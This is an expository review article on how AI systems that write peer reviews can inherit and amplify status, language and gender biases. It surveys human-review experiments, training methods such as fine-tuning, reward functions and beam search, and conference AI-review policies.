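# Bias in AI-written peer review: how it is learned and amplified, and whether controlled text generation can reduce it

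## How language models write reviews, and what counts as bias

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. Editors rely on the reviews to choose what to publish, and authors get criticism they can use. Large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next, now write some reviews wholly or partly. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), dates the first credible machine-written reviews of whole manuscripts to around 2023. The models learned from text that people wrote, and people do not judge papers on merit alone. A model may therefore have learned, for example, the common preference for famous universities, and it can apply that preference to thousands of papers in a day.

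### From submission to decision

Authors submit a manuscript, and the organisers assign it to several reviewers, usually unpaid researchers from the same field. Each reviewer writes a report on the paper's strengths and weaknesses, most often with a score. The authors can correct mistakes and respond to criticism in a rebuttal, which the reviewers consider when they discuss the paper. A senior reviewer or area chair then writes a meta-review, which sums up the reviews and recommends a decision. The conference chairs or the journal editor accepts or rejects the paper. According to the 2027 *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference, every submission receives at least three full reviews, a meta-review and a discussion, which together take several days of expert work. The conference accepts about a quarter of the papers.

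Large conferences vary the order of reviews and author replies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) splits reviewing for its 2027 conference into two phases. It rejects papers with sufficiently negative first-phase reviews without allowing a rebuttal. The remaining papers get additional reviewers, and only then do their authors reply. An unfair early review can therefore lead to a paper's rejection before its authors can point out what is wrong with the review.

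Venues also differ in whose identities they hide. In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows the other's identity, and authors leave their names and institutions off the manuscript. Most of the conferences in this section use double-blind review, which does not fully guarantee anonymity. AAAI, for example, lets authors post the same work online under their own names and only instructs reviewers not to search for it.

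### How a model comes to write a review

A review model nearly always starts out as a general one. In pretraining, developers run billions of pieces of text through a network and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. Verma (2026) explains in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that human annotators then compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer, and further training pushes the model towards answers of that kind. Through this process, the model picks up the values of the annotators and of the company that sells it. None of this has much to do with peer review, but general text is full of opinions about which universities and laboratories deserve admiration, and a model can learn those associations long before anyone gives it a paper to review.

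Fine-tuning is a second, narrower round of training on examples of the task. For each paper, it makes the model more likely to produce the words of a review that a human wrote. OpenReviewer, one system in the survey by Wu and colleagues, is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Another team built REVIEWER2 from 27,000 papers and 99,000 reviews, using one model to write questions about particular aspects of a paper and a second to write a review that answers them. Developers turned to fine-tuning because models without it tended to produce generic, overly positive reviews in the wrong format. But if the reviewers in the data were kinder to some authors than to others, a model that imitates them well will also learn to favor those authors.

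With reinforcement learning there is no single text to copy. The model writes a review, a formula or a second model grades it, and training makes high-scoring reviews more likely. REMOR, a system from 2025, uses a reward of roughly this form:

reward = w₁ × criticism + w₂ × examples + w₃ × suggestions + w₄ × overlap with a human review + …

The weights w reflect what people prefer in a review. REMOR trains its model by having it write several reviews of one paper and favouring those that score above the group's average. Bias can enter through the preferences behind the weights and through the overlap term, which rewards a review for resembling what a human wrote. In a related system, CycleResearcher, a reviewer model trained to mimic human scores supplies the reward for another model that writes papers. Any preference in the reviewer model could then shape both the papers and the scores they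 receive.

Prompting doesn't change the numbers inside the model. The user gives the model a manuscript and instructions, perhaps the venue's own guidelines, and it writes a review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes AAAI's more elaborate system for its 2026 conference. The system converts each paper to plain text and then works through five stages, on the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model can run code in two of the stages and search the web in the last. Every stage receives the results of all the earlier ones, so an early misjudgement can affect everything that follows. The system then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. Finally, an automatic quality check runs, and a person inspects the problems it flags.

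Biswas and colleagues did this because off-the-shelf models gave poor results when simply asked for a review. That finding may already be out of date. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 papers without outside tools, giving it only each anonymised manuscript and the guidelines that human reviewers had received. They compared the results with 134 reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge from a different company and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews. This is strong evidence about quality but little evidence about favouritism towards well-known authors, because the manuscripts carried no names, and a thorough, accurate review can still be harsher on one group than on another.

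### Where reviewers and conferences use them

King and Worthington call the AAAI-26 pilot the "largest deployment to date". The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, and each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. Generating the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. Reviewing was double-blind. The AI reviews carried no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, but senior committee members could read them when deciding which papers went on to the second phase. In a voluntary survey that drew 5,834 responses, 53.9% of those asked about an AI review judged it useful. Among reviewers and committee members, 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper, which is not a trivial share across thousands of papers. Verma objects that the account of the pilot contains little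 about the values and preferences of the models used.

Conferences have since moved the AI review later in the process. For its 2027 meeting, AAAI will show it to reviewers only after they have submitted their own, and will also give senior committee members AI-written summaries of the reviewers' discussion. AISTATS will generate a review of factual correctness for every 2027 submission, hide it from reviewers while they write and release it when the rebuttal begins. Under both arrangements, reviewers write their first reports without seeing the AI review, but it is still part of the discussion that leads to the decision. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools being piloted by the organisers of CHI 2027, a conference on human-computer interaction. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed an experiment that randomly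 assigns consenting reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with guided AI help.

Venues differ widely on whether reviewers may use AI on their own initiative. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, read the rules of 111 venues in May 2026. Of the 63 AI conferences, 51% allowed some use, 27% had no policy and 21% banned it. Of the 48 medical journals, 58% banned it, and most of those that allowed some use forbade reviewers to upload the manuscript. The publisher Elsevier has a similar confidentiality rule. Panda (2026), in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, says that reviewers may use AI to improve a report they have already written but should not share the manuscript with it.

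Newer rules tend to require disclosure. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to say so and attach an original assessment they wrote themselves. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from a quantum information conference, also requires disclosure and holds the reviewer responsible for every claim. Two computer vision conferences are stricter. In 2026, CVPR forbade reviewers to generate, translate or paraphrase reviews with a language model. For 2027, WACV lists machine-generated reviews as highly irresponsible behaviour that can lead to the rejection of reviewers' own submissions.

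Some reviewers use language models even when they are banned from doing so. ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 banned some reviewers from using AI at all and let others use it to understand a paper or polish their prose, but not to judge the paper. In an anonymous survey reported in Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), 22.5% of reviewers under the full ban said they had used a model anyway. The organisers rejected 497 papers because of reviewers who broke the rules, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an estimate that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. That figure may be too high, because current detectors often mistake reviews written by a person with some AI help for fully generated ones.

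### What counts as bias

Bias in reviewing means treating papers differently for reasons unrelated to their merit. Examples include giving a paper a lower score because its author works at an unknown university, or using a harsher tone because its English is unfashionable but equally clear. Lowering a score for a flawed proof is not bias. Researchers often look for bias using status cues, which are information about an author's standing rather than the text under review, such as the author's university, seniority or publication record.

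By this definition, leniency alone is not bias, because a reviewer who adds two points to every paper favours none of them. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two accepted about two-thirds. On 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, Fichtl and colleagues found an average human score of 4.3, against 6.8 from GPT-5 and 7.9 from both Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3. This leniency makes the models poor at screening submissions.

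An inherited bias is a difference in treatment between groups that a model takes over from human-made training data. An amplified bias is a gap between groups that is larger in the model's output than in the human judgments it is compared with. The disparity difference puts a number on the second:

Δ = (gap in generated reviews) − (gap in human reviews)

Suppose humans and three models score the same papers, half from well-known universities and half from little-known ones. All the numbers here are invented.

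| Reviewer | Well-known | Little-known | Gap | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Model X | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model Y | 7.2 | 6.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Model Z | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0 | −0.4 |

Model X scores papers one point higher than the human reviewers do, but its gap is the same as theirs. If the human gap reflects prejudice, X has reproduced all of it, so a Δ of zero doesn't show that a model is fair. Model Y's gap is twice the human one. Model Z may look the fairest only because it gives every paper the same high score. A model whose scores don't separate good papers from bad will show small gaps between almost any two groups. Fichtl and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 4 Scout, which gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03, while human reviewers had separated them by 1.53 points.

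Part of the human gap may reflect merit, if the well-known universities submitted somewhat better papers. Subtracting the human gap removes that part only if the model and the humans respond to quality equally strongly, and some of Model Y's extra 0.4 could come from a stronger response to quality. Changing only the university's name on a paper avoids this problem because the paper's merit stays the same, but it gives no human gap to subtract unless people also review the altered versions. Δ can also be positive when the model is unbiased. For example, if humans favour the little-known group by 0.2 and the model favours neither group, Δ is +0.2.

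### The claim about inheritance, amplification and control

Controllable text generation methods make a language model's output meet a chosen condition, such as a tone, an aspect to cover, a structure or a verdict. In reviewing, the same method could make a model's reviews of every paper harsher, or keep them from depending on who wrote the paper.

Wu and colleagues connect this with bias in a short paragraph in an appendix to their survey. They call bias a "critical and still under-explored challenge" and warn that review systems may inherit and amplify the human biases in their training data. They add that control could make the problem worse or help make reviewers fairer. Reducing the bias requires measuring it first, which they think calls for "bias benchmarks" made specifically for science.

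The paragraph cites no evidence for any of this. In the main text, Wu and colleagues cite one study, by von Wedel and colleagues in 2024, as showing that language models can favour authors from highly ranked institutions when they see the affiliation. This favouritism is bias by the definition above, but the finding alone does not establish where the models learned it or whether human reviewers show it to a lesser degree. The survey's selection rules may partly explain why it cites so little evidence. Wu and colleagues left out studies that predict or analyse review scores without generating review text, which could exclude an audit that only records how a score changes when the author's university changes.

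The claims also need different kinds of evidence. To show inheritance, a researcher has to find the bias in human reviews and then trace it into a model that learned from them. To show amplification, the researcher has to compare human and machine judgments of the same papers. A claim about control requires an experiment that changes one setting and records which papers are judged more or less favorably as a result.

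## Trials and records of human peer review: the biases a model could learn

The most direct way to look for bias in human reviewers is to show authors' names to some of them, hide the names from others, and compare how the two groups judge the same kind of paper.

### Reviewers who see names and reviewers who don't

The best-known early trial took place at the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, between 1987 and 1989. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, compared 1,498 submissions, half of which went to referees who could not see the authors' names. Those referees were more critical, and the acceptance rate was lower. Hiding names made little difference to authors at top-ranked universities or to those at colleges and low-ranked universities, but authors at near-top universities and outside academia did worse. Largent and Snodgrass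 (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, report that acceptance fell by more than seven percentage points in some of these middle groups, a large drop at a journal that accepted 15% of men's papers with names visible and 11% with names hidden. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, describe the loss as falling on top-ranked institutions, but according to Blank's abstract it fell one tier lower.

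Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran a different kind of trial at a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two halves and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each half. One half saw names and affiliations and the other did not. They then modelled the chance that a single-blind reviewer would give a positive score:

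log odds = −1.83 + 0.80q + 0.74 (top company) + 0.49 (famous author) + 0.46 (top university) + …

Here q is the paper's quality as rated by its double-blind reviewers, measured in standard deviations. A coefficient of 0.49 multiplies the odds by e^0.49, or 1.63. If a paper would otherwise have a one-in-three chance of a positive score, having a famous author raises that to about 45%, a top university to 44% and a top company to 51%.

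These estimates may be somewhat too high. Reviewers at WSDM bid for the papers they want, and those who saw names bid for 22% fewer papers and preferred those from top universities and companies. The two groups of reviewers may therefore have differed in how much they liked their assigned papers before reading them. The quality measure is also rough, since the ratings of two double-blind reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If papers from top universities are better than q indicates, some of the estimated favouritism will reflect that extra quality. On the other hand, even the single-blind reviewers read manuscripts without names on them, which Tomkins and colleagues think probably weakened the effect.

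*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal* (Uchida, 2025) avoided the bidding problem by assigning 657 short submissions to reviewers at random within their subfields at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. Reviewers who saw names scored students about half a point below more senior applicants on a ten-point scale. Without names, the gap was 0.18 points. The gap between applicants from top-20 universities and those from lower-ranked ones also shrank, by about 30%, but after a correction for testing several traits this change could easily be chance (p = 0.18). As in Blank's trial, the universities just below the top seemed to lose most.

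Uchida followed the submissions for five years to test whether authors' names help reviewers pick better papers, as they might if a good record predicts good work. Papers that blind reviewers would have chosen did about as well in citations and publication as those that non-blind reviewers would have chosen. At least at this conference, names changed which papers got in without helping reviewers pick better ones.

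The largest effect comes from an experiment on a single finance paper. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a manuscript by two members of their team: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same university, so affiliation could not explain any difference. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named neither author, and the manuscript then showed reviewers Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The 313 reports came out as follows.

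| Author shown | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more often that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions, so the name affected their view of the paper's contents as well as their final recommendation. But few submissions have a Nobel laureate as an author, and results from one paper can't show how large the effect is for others. The penalty for the unknown author also depended on who agreed to review. When the invitation itself named Inoua, those who accepted were milder, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

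### Why other studies find little

Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate an abstract. Everyone in a field read the same abstract, but it was attributed to an author at a high-status American university, a lower-status American one or a lower-status one abroad. The author's university hardly affected the ratings. On a 16-point scale, the 99% confidence intervals ruled out average differences larger than about 0.3 points. In separate analyses by field, only two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the lower-status university.

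The study was large, so a small sample doesn't explain why its result differs from Huber's. But the cue was much weaker, because an affiliation line is easy to overlook and a good university is weaker evidence of an author's ability than a Nobel Prize. The participants also had nothing at stake and were asked to read one short abstract carefully. A tired reviewer with ten full papers may rely more on a name, and Nielsen and colleagues say that effects could be larger in real reviewing. Their experiment also could not detect scientists who skip work from unfamiliar places.

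Status may also matter most when a paper's merit is unclear. Largent and Snodgrass cite a review of experiments in which people rated the same work under a man's or a woman's name. The difference in ratings was close to zero for high-quality work and larger for middling work. This fits Blank's finding that middle-ranked universities were the ones affected, although a university's rank is a poor guide to the quality of a single submission. If status does matter most when merit is unclear, studies that use only excellent papers will tend to miss the bias.

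Some well-known results are hard to interpret because they lack a comparison group. Largent and Snodgrass describe a 1982 experiment in which two psychologists resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure affiliations. Three journals recognized the papers. The others rejected eight of the remaining nine, often citing serious flaws in method. Nobody resubmitted the papers under the original authors' names, so the rejections could reflect either status bias or ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

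Reviewers disagree a great deal. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, found only 40% overlap between the papers rated highest with and without author names, and attributed part of the difference to noise. Reviewers who saw names favoured senior co-authors and disfavoured Asian first authors compared with white ones. They also favoured first authors who were PhD students, whereas students fared worse at Cosyne, so there is no single human bias to compare a model with.

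Observational studies use ordinary records instead of an experiment. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers*, which covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences, reports that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers when reviewing was single-blind, after accounting for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences that choose single-blind review may still differ in other ways, such as how tightly knit their communities are. Evidence on country is similarly limited. Largent and Snodgrass cite a study of a medical journal in which reviewers everywhere rated American papers more highly, and American reviewers favored them most, but the records did not show whether those papers were better.

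### Gender

The trials are inconclusive on gender bias. In Blank's data, women's acceptance rate was 3.8 percentage points below men's when referees saw names and one point below when they didn't. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, perhaps because women had written too few of the papers. At WSDM, having a female author multiplied the odds of a positive score by 0.78. This effect was also not significant, but it became significant when Tomkins and colleagues pooled their result with earlier experiments. Uchida found no significant effect.

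Journal records are much larger. Howell and colleagues point to an analysis of nearly 350,000 submissions to 145 journals, which found no systematic disadvantage for women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions. Papers with more women among their authors got slightly better reviews in biomedicine and the social sciences and slightly worse ones in the life and physical sciences. Even between all-male and all-female teams, the predicted difference in review scores was under 4%. Fox and Paine's *Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals* (2019) covers more than 23,000 manuscripts in ecology and evolution. Papers with a female first author got slightly worse scores and more rejections after review, partly because men and women tended to have different roles as authors. The two results are compatible, since ecology is a life science and the larger analysis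 also found a small difference in reviews in the life sciences.

Equal treatment in such records doesn't rule out bias, because the records contain no separate measure of the papers' quality. If women on average submit better papers, equal scores would mean that reviewers hold them to a higher standard. There is some evidence of this in economics. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* summarises work showing that women's articles in four economics journals gather more citations than men's, and that women rewrite their abstracts more heavily during review. A model trained on the scores alone would learn this higher standard even if its data showed no gap between men and women.

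### Bias in the wording of reviews

Review models learn mainly from text, so a bias in the wording could reach them even if they never saw a score. Manzoor and Shah (2020), in *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text*, looked for one at ICLR, a machine learning conference that used single-blind review in 2017 and double-blind review in 2018. They trained a simple classifier to guess from the words of a review which group a paper's authors belonged to, for example by affiliation. If it guesses well, reviewers wrote differently about the two groups. But the groups may also study different subjects, which would show up in the reviews too. A second classifier therefore made the same guess from the paper's abstract, and Manzoor and Shah divided one result by the other:

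D = accuracy from review text ÷ accuracy from abstracts

"Accuracy" here means a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. The bias is the change in D between the two years. This works if nothing except the hiding of names changed the difference between the groups. Harsher reviewers in 2018 would not distort the result if they were harsher to everyone, but a new topic that reviewers liked and that one group worked on more could.

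Manzoor and Shah found a statistically significant bias by affiliation and none by perceived gender. The review scores, which the classifiers never saw, showed the same pattern. A model that imitates the 2017 reviews could therefore learn to write differently about papers from different institutions. The method doesn't identify which words differ, so a developer couldn't simply delete them from the training data.

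### What public review data can pass on

Journals rarely publish reviews of papers they reject, and developers rely heavily on conferences that do. Wu and colleagues list several training sets built from ICLR reviews, including one for ReviewRL, a system trained on papers from the 2025 conference. ICLR has withheld authors' names from reviewers since 2018. But public collections that reach back to ICLR 2017 include single-blind reviews, and MOPRD covers many disciplines, including some that commonly show reviewers the names.

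If blinding works, a reviewer's score can depend on the text but not on the name:

E[score | text, name] = E[score | text]

In such data, the same text has the same expected score whoever wrote it. Learning this relationship perfectly would not teach a model to change its score when someone adds "Stanford University" to the first page. Huber and colleagues found that changing the author's name on one paper moved the rejection rate from 65% to 23%. A model cannot learn that effect directly from these data.

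Largent and Snodgrass report that attempts to hide authors' identities succeeded in only 53 to 79% of cases across a range of fields. A reviewer who recognises a laboratory from its datasets or self-citations may be kinder to it, and a model trained on such reviews can then learn to favour those features. Developers can also put names back by accident if they mix the final versions of accepted papers, which carry authors' names, with rejected manuscripts, which may stay anonymous. A model trained on that mix could learn to rate named papers higher.

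A model could also learn to use a university's name as a shortcut. At Cosyne, blind reviewers still scored applicants from top-20 universities 0.54 points higher than the rest, presumably because of something in the submissions. A model that misses some of what those reviewers noticed could rely on the university's name instead. Removing author details from the training input prevents this.

A model trained on double-blind reviews can still learn preferences about topic, language and style, and these can affect groups of authors differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers give papers on a fashionable topic an average score of 6.2 and papers of equal merit on another topic 5.4. If 70% of one group's papers are on the fashionable topic and only 30% of another's, the first group will average 5.96 and the second 5.64. A model can learn to reproduce that gap of 0.32 even if its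 training data contains no author names. A preference for polished English could have the same effect, because polished English is easier to produce for people who grew up speaking the language or can pay an editor.

A preference for famous universities as such must come mostly from other text, such as news stories, rankings, biographies and CVs. Howell and colleagues had an OpenAI model write CVs for invented researchers at famous and little-known universities. The two sets of CVs differed sharply in productivity and impact, by more than national figures would justify. This shows that the model links prestige with achievement even when there is no paper to review, though it doesn't identify the documents the model learned from. Fine-tuning on anonymous reviews would not necessarily weaken that link, because those reviews contain no examples of a famous and an unknown author getting the same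 score for the same work.

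## Evidence from training: how bias enters a review model and how it grows

### Associations that come before any review

Howell and colleagues used gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write their invented CVs. They combined 40 made-up names with four American universities and ten fields, and generated five CVs for each combination, 8,000 in all. Two of the universities, Harvard and Stanford, are famous. The other two, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, are little-known public universities in the same states.

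| Average per CV | Harvard or Stanford | Little-known universities |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 39.3 | 14.8 |
| Citations per paper in its first year | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Impact factor of the journals (how often others cite their papers) | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The odds that the model gave someone tenure (a permanent post) were about 26 times higher at the famous universities, after adjusting for field, gender and race. In reality, tenure is more common at American universities that do less research.

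The gap in publications may be partly accurate, since professors at research universities publish more on average and the prompt asked for realistic CVs. The tenure gap is harder to explain that way, because a model that had learned only the facts would have produced the opposite gap. The cause may be that news stories and biographies mostly cover senior professors at famous universities.

The CVs also differed by gender and race. Women averaged 24.5 publications and men 29.6. White academics averaged 34.1, compared with 27.1 for Black, 26.7 for Hispanic and 23.7 for Asian academics. Howell and colleagues report that 31.1% of the women and 54.6% of the men had tenure, a wider gap than the national one (40.8% and 53.7%). But the exact size of the gap in the CVs is uncertain, because the publication averages imply that only about a quarter of all the academics had tenure, which doesn't fit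 the reported shares.

These CVs are only indirect evidence that a model would write biased reviews. The prompt stated the university's prestige and the person's gender and race outright, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would infer them from the first page of a manuscript. The model had also been through later training, so the result can't be attributed to pretraining alone. Finally, a model can have an association without it affecting how the model judges papers. When Howell and colleagues had a different OpenAI model score papers, gender made little difference on average, although the CVs had clearly favoured men.

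### What a model picked up from conference reviews

Fine-tuning on reviews could add new biases to these associations. The most detailed measurements are old and come from *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021). Yuan, Liu and Neubig trained BART, an early model that turns one text into another, on reviews from ICLR 2017–2020 and NeurIPS 2016–2019. BART can't read a whole paper, so they built six versions that received different extracts. The version they examined most closely received only the introduction.

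To compare the reviews, they had students mark every remark on originality, clarity and other aspects in 1,000 human reviews, and trained a second model to do the same for the rest. Each review's score for an aspect was the percentage of its remarks on that aspect that were positive. A review that didn't mention the aspect scored 50.

Yuan and colleagues classed 651 of 875 test papers as "native" and the other 224 as "non-native". A paper counted as native if at least one author appeared to be a native English speaker or, failing that, if the authors' institution was in an English-speaking country. They calculated the disparity difference, which is positive when the model favoured native papers more than human reviewers did.

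| Aspect | Introduction-only version | Range across all six versions |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | +18.7 | +15.8 to +24.8 |
| Clarity | −13.3 | −15.2 to −9.9 |
| Soundness | +3.8 | +3.8 to +28.8 |
| Comparison with other work | +2.4 | −2.1 to +19.1 |
| Motivation | −0.7 | −0.7 to +3.1 |
| Substance | −3.7 | −13.4 to +0.7 |
| Replicability | +0.7 | −10.6 to +0.7 |

Human reviewers rated native and non-native papers fairly similarly on originality, but the model was much harsher on the non-native papers. On clarity, human reviewers clearly favoured native papers, and the model narrowed the gap. An average over all the aspects would have hidden both changes.

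Yuan and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. With groups of this size, chance should rarely move a difference by more than about 11 points, even if the scores vary as widely as possible. The differences for originality and clarity are therefore probably not due to chance, while most of the smaller ones could be. The originality and clarity differences each have the same direction in all six versions, but the versions shared training data and test papers, so this is weaker support than six separate studies would be.

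The cause of the originality gap is less clear. The conferences had accepted 66.5% of the native papers and 50.0% of the non-native ones, so the groups may have differed in quality. But the gap probably did not grow because the model responded more strongly to quality, since the model was bad at telling good papers from weak ones. On 28 papers that Yuan and colleagues checked by hand, its recommendations contradicted the conference's decision more often than they matched it.

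Differences in topic are a more plausible explanation. Researchers in different countries may work on different subjects, and the model may have learned that reviewers call some subjects unoriginal. Part of the gap could also come from the scoring. A review that doesn't mention originality is scored as 50, which pulls both groups towards the middle. A model that comments on originality more often than humans do will therefore show a larger gap, even if its comments are no more lopsided. Human and generated reviews covered about the same number of aspects for the introduction-only version, but they could still have differed in how often they mentioned originality.

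A newer experiment controls for topic and quality. In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 504 papers in two versions, one in English typical of native writers and one in English typical of non-native writers, with the same content. Six recent models then reviewed both versions. The differences between the reviews of the two versions were small and varied from model to model, which suggests that non-native English itself did not cause most of Yuan's gap. This isn't a direct test, though, because the reviewers were general models, not models fine-tuned on old conference reviews.

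Yuan and colleagues also compared papers that were public as preprints during reviewing with papers that were not. Human reviewers favoured the preprints on every aspect, perhaps partly because they knew who had written them. The model also favoured them, although it had no information about whether a paper was public. For the introduction-only version, the disparity differences stayed below six points. One explanation is that the preprints were better papers. Their authors may already have revised them after an earlier rejection, and the conferences accepted 78% of them, compared with 58% of the other papers. Another explanation is that the model learned favouritism from features of the text.

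### When resembling the reviewers counts as success

Yuan and colleagues compared groups, but developers more often test a review model by checking how closely it agrees with human reviewers overall. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) acknowledge that their evaluation assumes "similarity to human reviews equals quality" and that this may not always hold. On 400 papers, their model's recommendation matched that of at least one human reviewer 55.5% of the time, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o. It missed the average human score by 0.96 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.34 for GPT-4o. They also had GPT-4o judge which review in a pair was closer to those of the human experts.

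A test like this counts imitated bias as a success. Suppose two papers both deserve a 6, but reviewers give one a 5.5 because its topic is unfashionable. A model that gives both papers a 6 will be half a point off on the unfashionable one, so it will do worse on the test than a model that shares the reviewers' prejudice and matches both of their scores.

Reinforcement learning can turn this measurement into a training target. *ReviewRL* (2025) describes a system whose reward depends partly on the distance between the model's score ŝ and the average human score s. The reward follows a bell curve:

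reward = exp(−(ŝ − s)² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the two scores move apart. If σ is 1, the model receives the full reward of 1 for giving the unfashionable paper 5.5 and 0.88 for giving it 6, so training makes the lower score more likely. Other parts of the reward cover format and the quality of the analysis, but they would cancel this effect only if they happened to favour the fairer review.

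OpenReviewer could also have learned to use a university's name as a shortcut. ICLR and NeurIPS reviewers normally don't see who wrote a paper, but Idahl and Ahmadi could no longer get the anonymous manuscripts for some venues, so they trained the model on versions with the authors' names.

*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) rewards features of the review itself and the review's overlap in wording with the manuscript, but not agreement with the human verdict. When Taechoyotin and Acuna set the reward weights from readers' preferences, criticism received almost no weight. Biases can still come from the earlier fine-tuning, which used reviews from ICLR 2017–2020, including the single-blind year.

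Other developers have replaced the human verdict with a different training target. *ActReview* (2026) grades each generated review against a fixed rubric, which removes the direct reward for copying a reviewer's score but makes the result depend on the rubric's criteria. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains a model on 5,567 accepted papers so that its ratings follow the number of citations each paper later received. This might correct for reviewers who undervalued good work, but citations can be biased too. If researchers cite famous colleagues more than unknown ones, a model trained to predict citations could learn to favour famous authors.

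Some training reviews are partly machine-written. *Graph-Guided Passage Retrieval for Author-Centric Structured Feedback* (2025) fine-tunes Mistral and Llama models on reviews of ICLR 2024 papers that GPT-4 had merged into one text per paper, and treats these merged reviews as the gold standard. If GPT-4 dropped some criticisms or softened others unevenly, the new models would learn its choices along with the reviewers' opinions. Comparing the merged reviews with the originals, group by group, would show whether this happened.

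### Does preference training correct some biases and leave others?

Howell and colleagues suggest that preference training, the stage in which annotators choose between a model's answers, has reduced bias by gender and race but not by university. Companies have strong reasons to prevent sexist or racist answers, and annotators would probably notice them, but few people would object to an answer that is slightly more favourable to Stanford. This explanation fits several audits, in which gender and race effects are mostly small and sometimes reversed, while models favour famous universities more consistently.

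It is still a hypothesis, though *Justice in Judgment* (2025) offers some indirect support. It finds that models can give neutral-looking final scores while the probabilities behind those scores favour one group, and it attributes the difference to later training that hides the bias without removing it. But whole-number scores would hide a small bias even in a model without such training. A model whose probabilities average 6.1 for one author and 6.4 for another may well give both a 6.

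The model that wrote the synthetic CVs was a finished commercial product, and it still gave women and minority academics fewer publications. If preference training reduced bias, it must have done so more in how models evaluate people than in the details they generate about them.

Attempts to train bias away in other tasks have had mixed results. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models attach different traits to speakers of different dialects. When a model compared two speakers directly, fine-tuning against the bias reduced the gap between dialects for traits such as determination and rudeness but widened it for intelligence and politeness. A developer who checked only for rudeness would have missed the wider gaps.

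Researchers could test the hypothesis on an open model that is available both before and after preference training. They would give both versions the same papers with different names and universities attached. If the hypothesis is right, the gender and race gaps should be smaller after preference training, and the university gap should be about the same.

### How choosing the likeliest words enlarges a gap

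Even a model that has learned the exact frequency of human opinions can produce reviews that are more biased than the human ones. The model only assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and a separate rule, called the decoding method, chooses one of the fragments. Yuan and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the four most likely drafts at each step and outputs the best of them at the end. The result is close to the most probable review.

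The sentence "The paper is well-written and easy to follow" occurred in the reviews of just over 10% of the training papers, but in more than 90% of the generated reviews. This is probably because reviewers word other opinions in many different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of reviews praise the writing in exactly the same words, while 50% criticise it in 500 different ways, each appearing in 0.1% of reviews. The praise is then a hundred times more likely than any single criticism, even though five times as many reviewers were critical.

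This may also explain the smaller clarity gap, since the stock sentence praises clarity. A model that includes it in nearly every review will praise the clarity of native and non-native papers about equally, whether or not it detects differences in their writing. The same process could have widened the originality gap, because reviewers also have stock phrases for limited novelty. If such a phrase was only slightly more probable for one group's papers, beam search could have chosen it far more often for that group.

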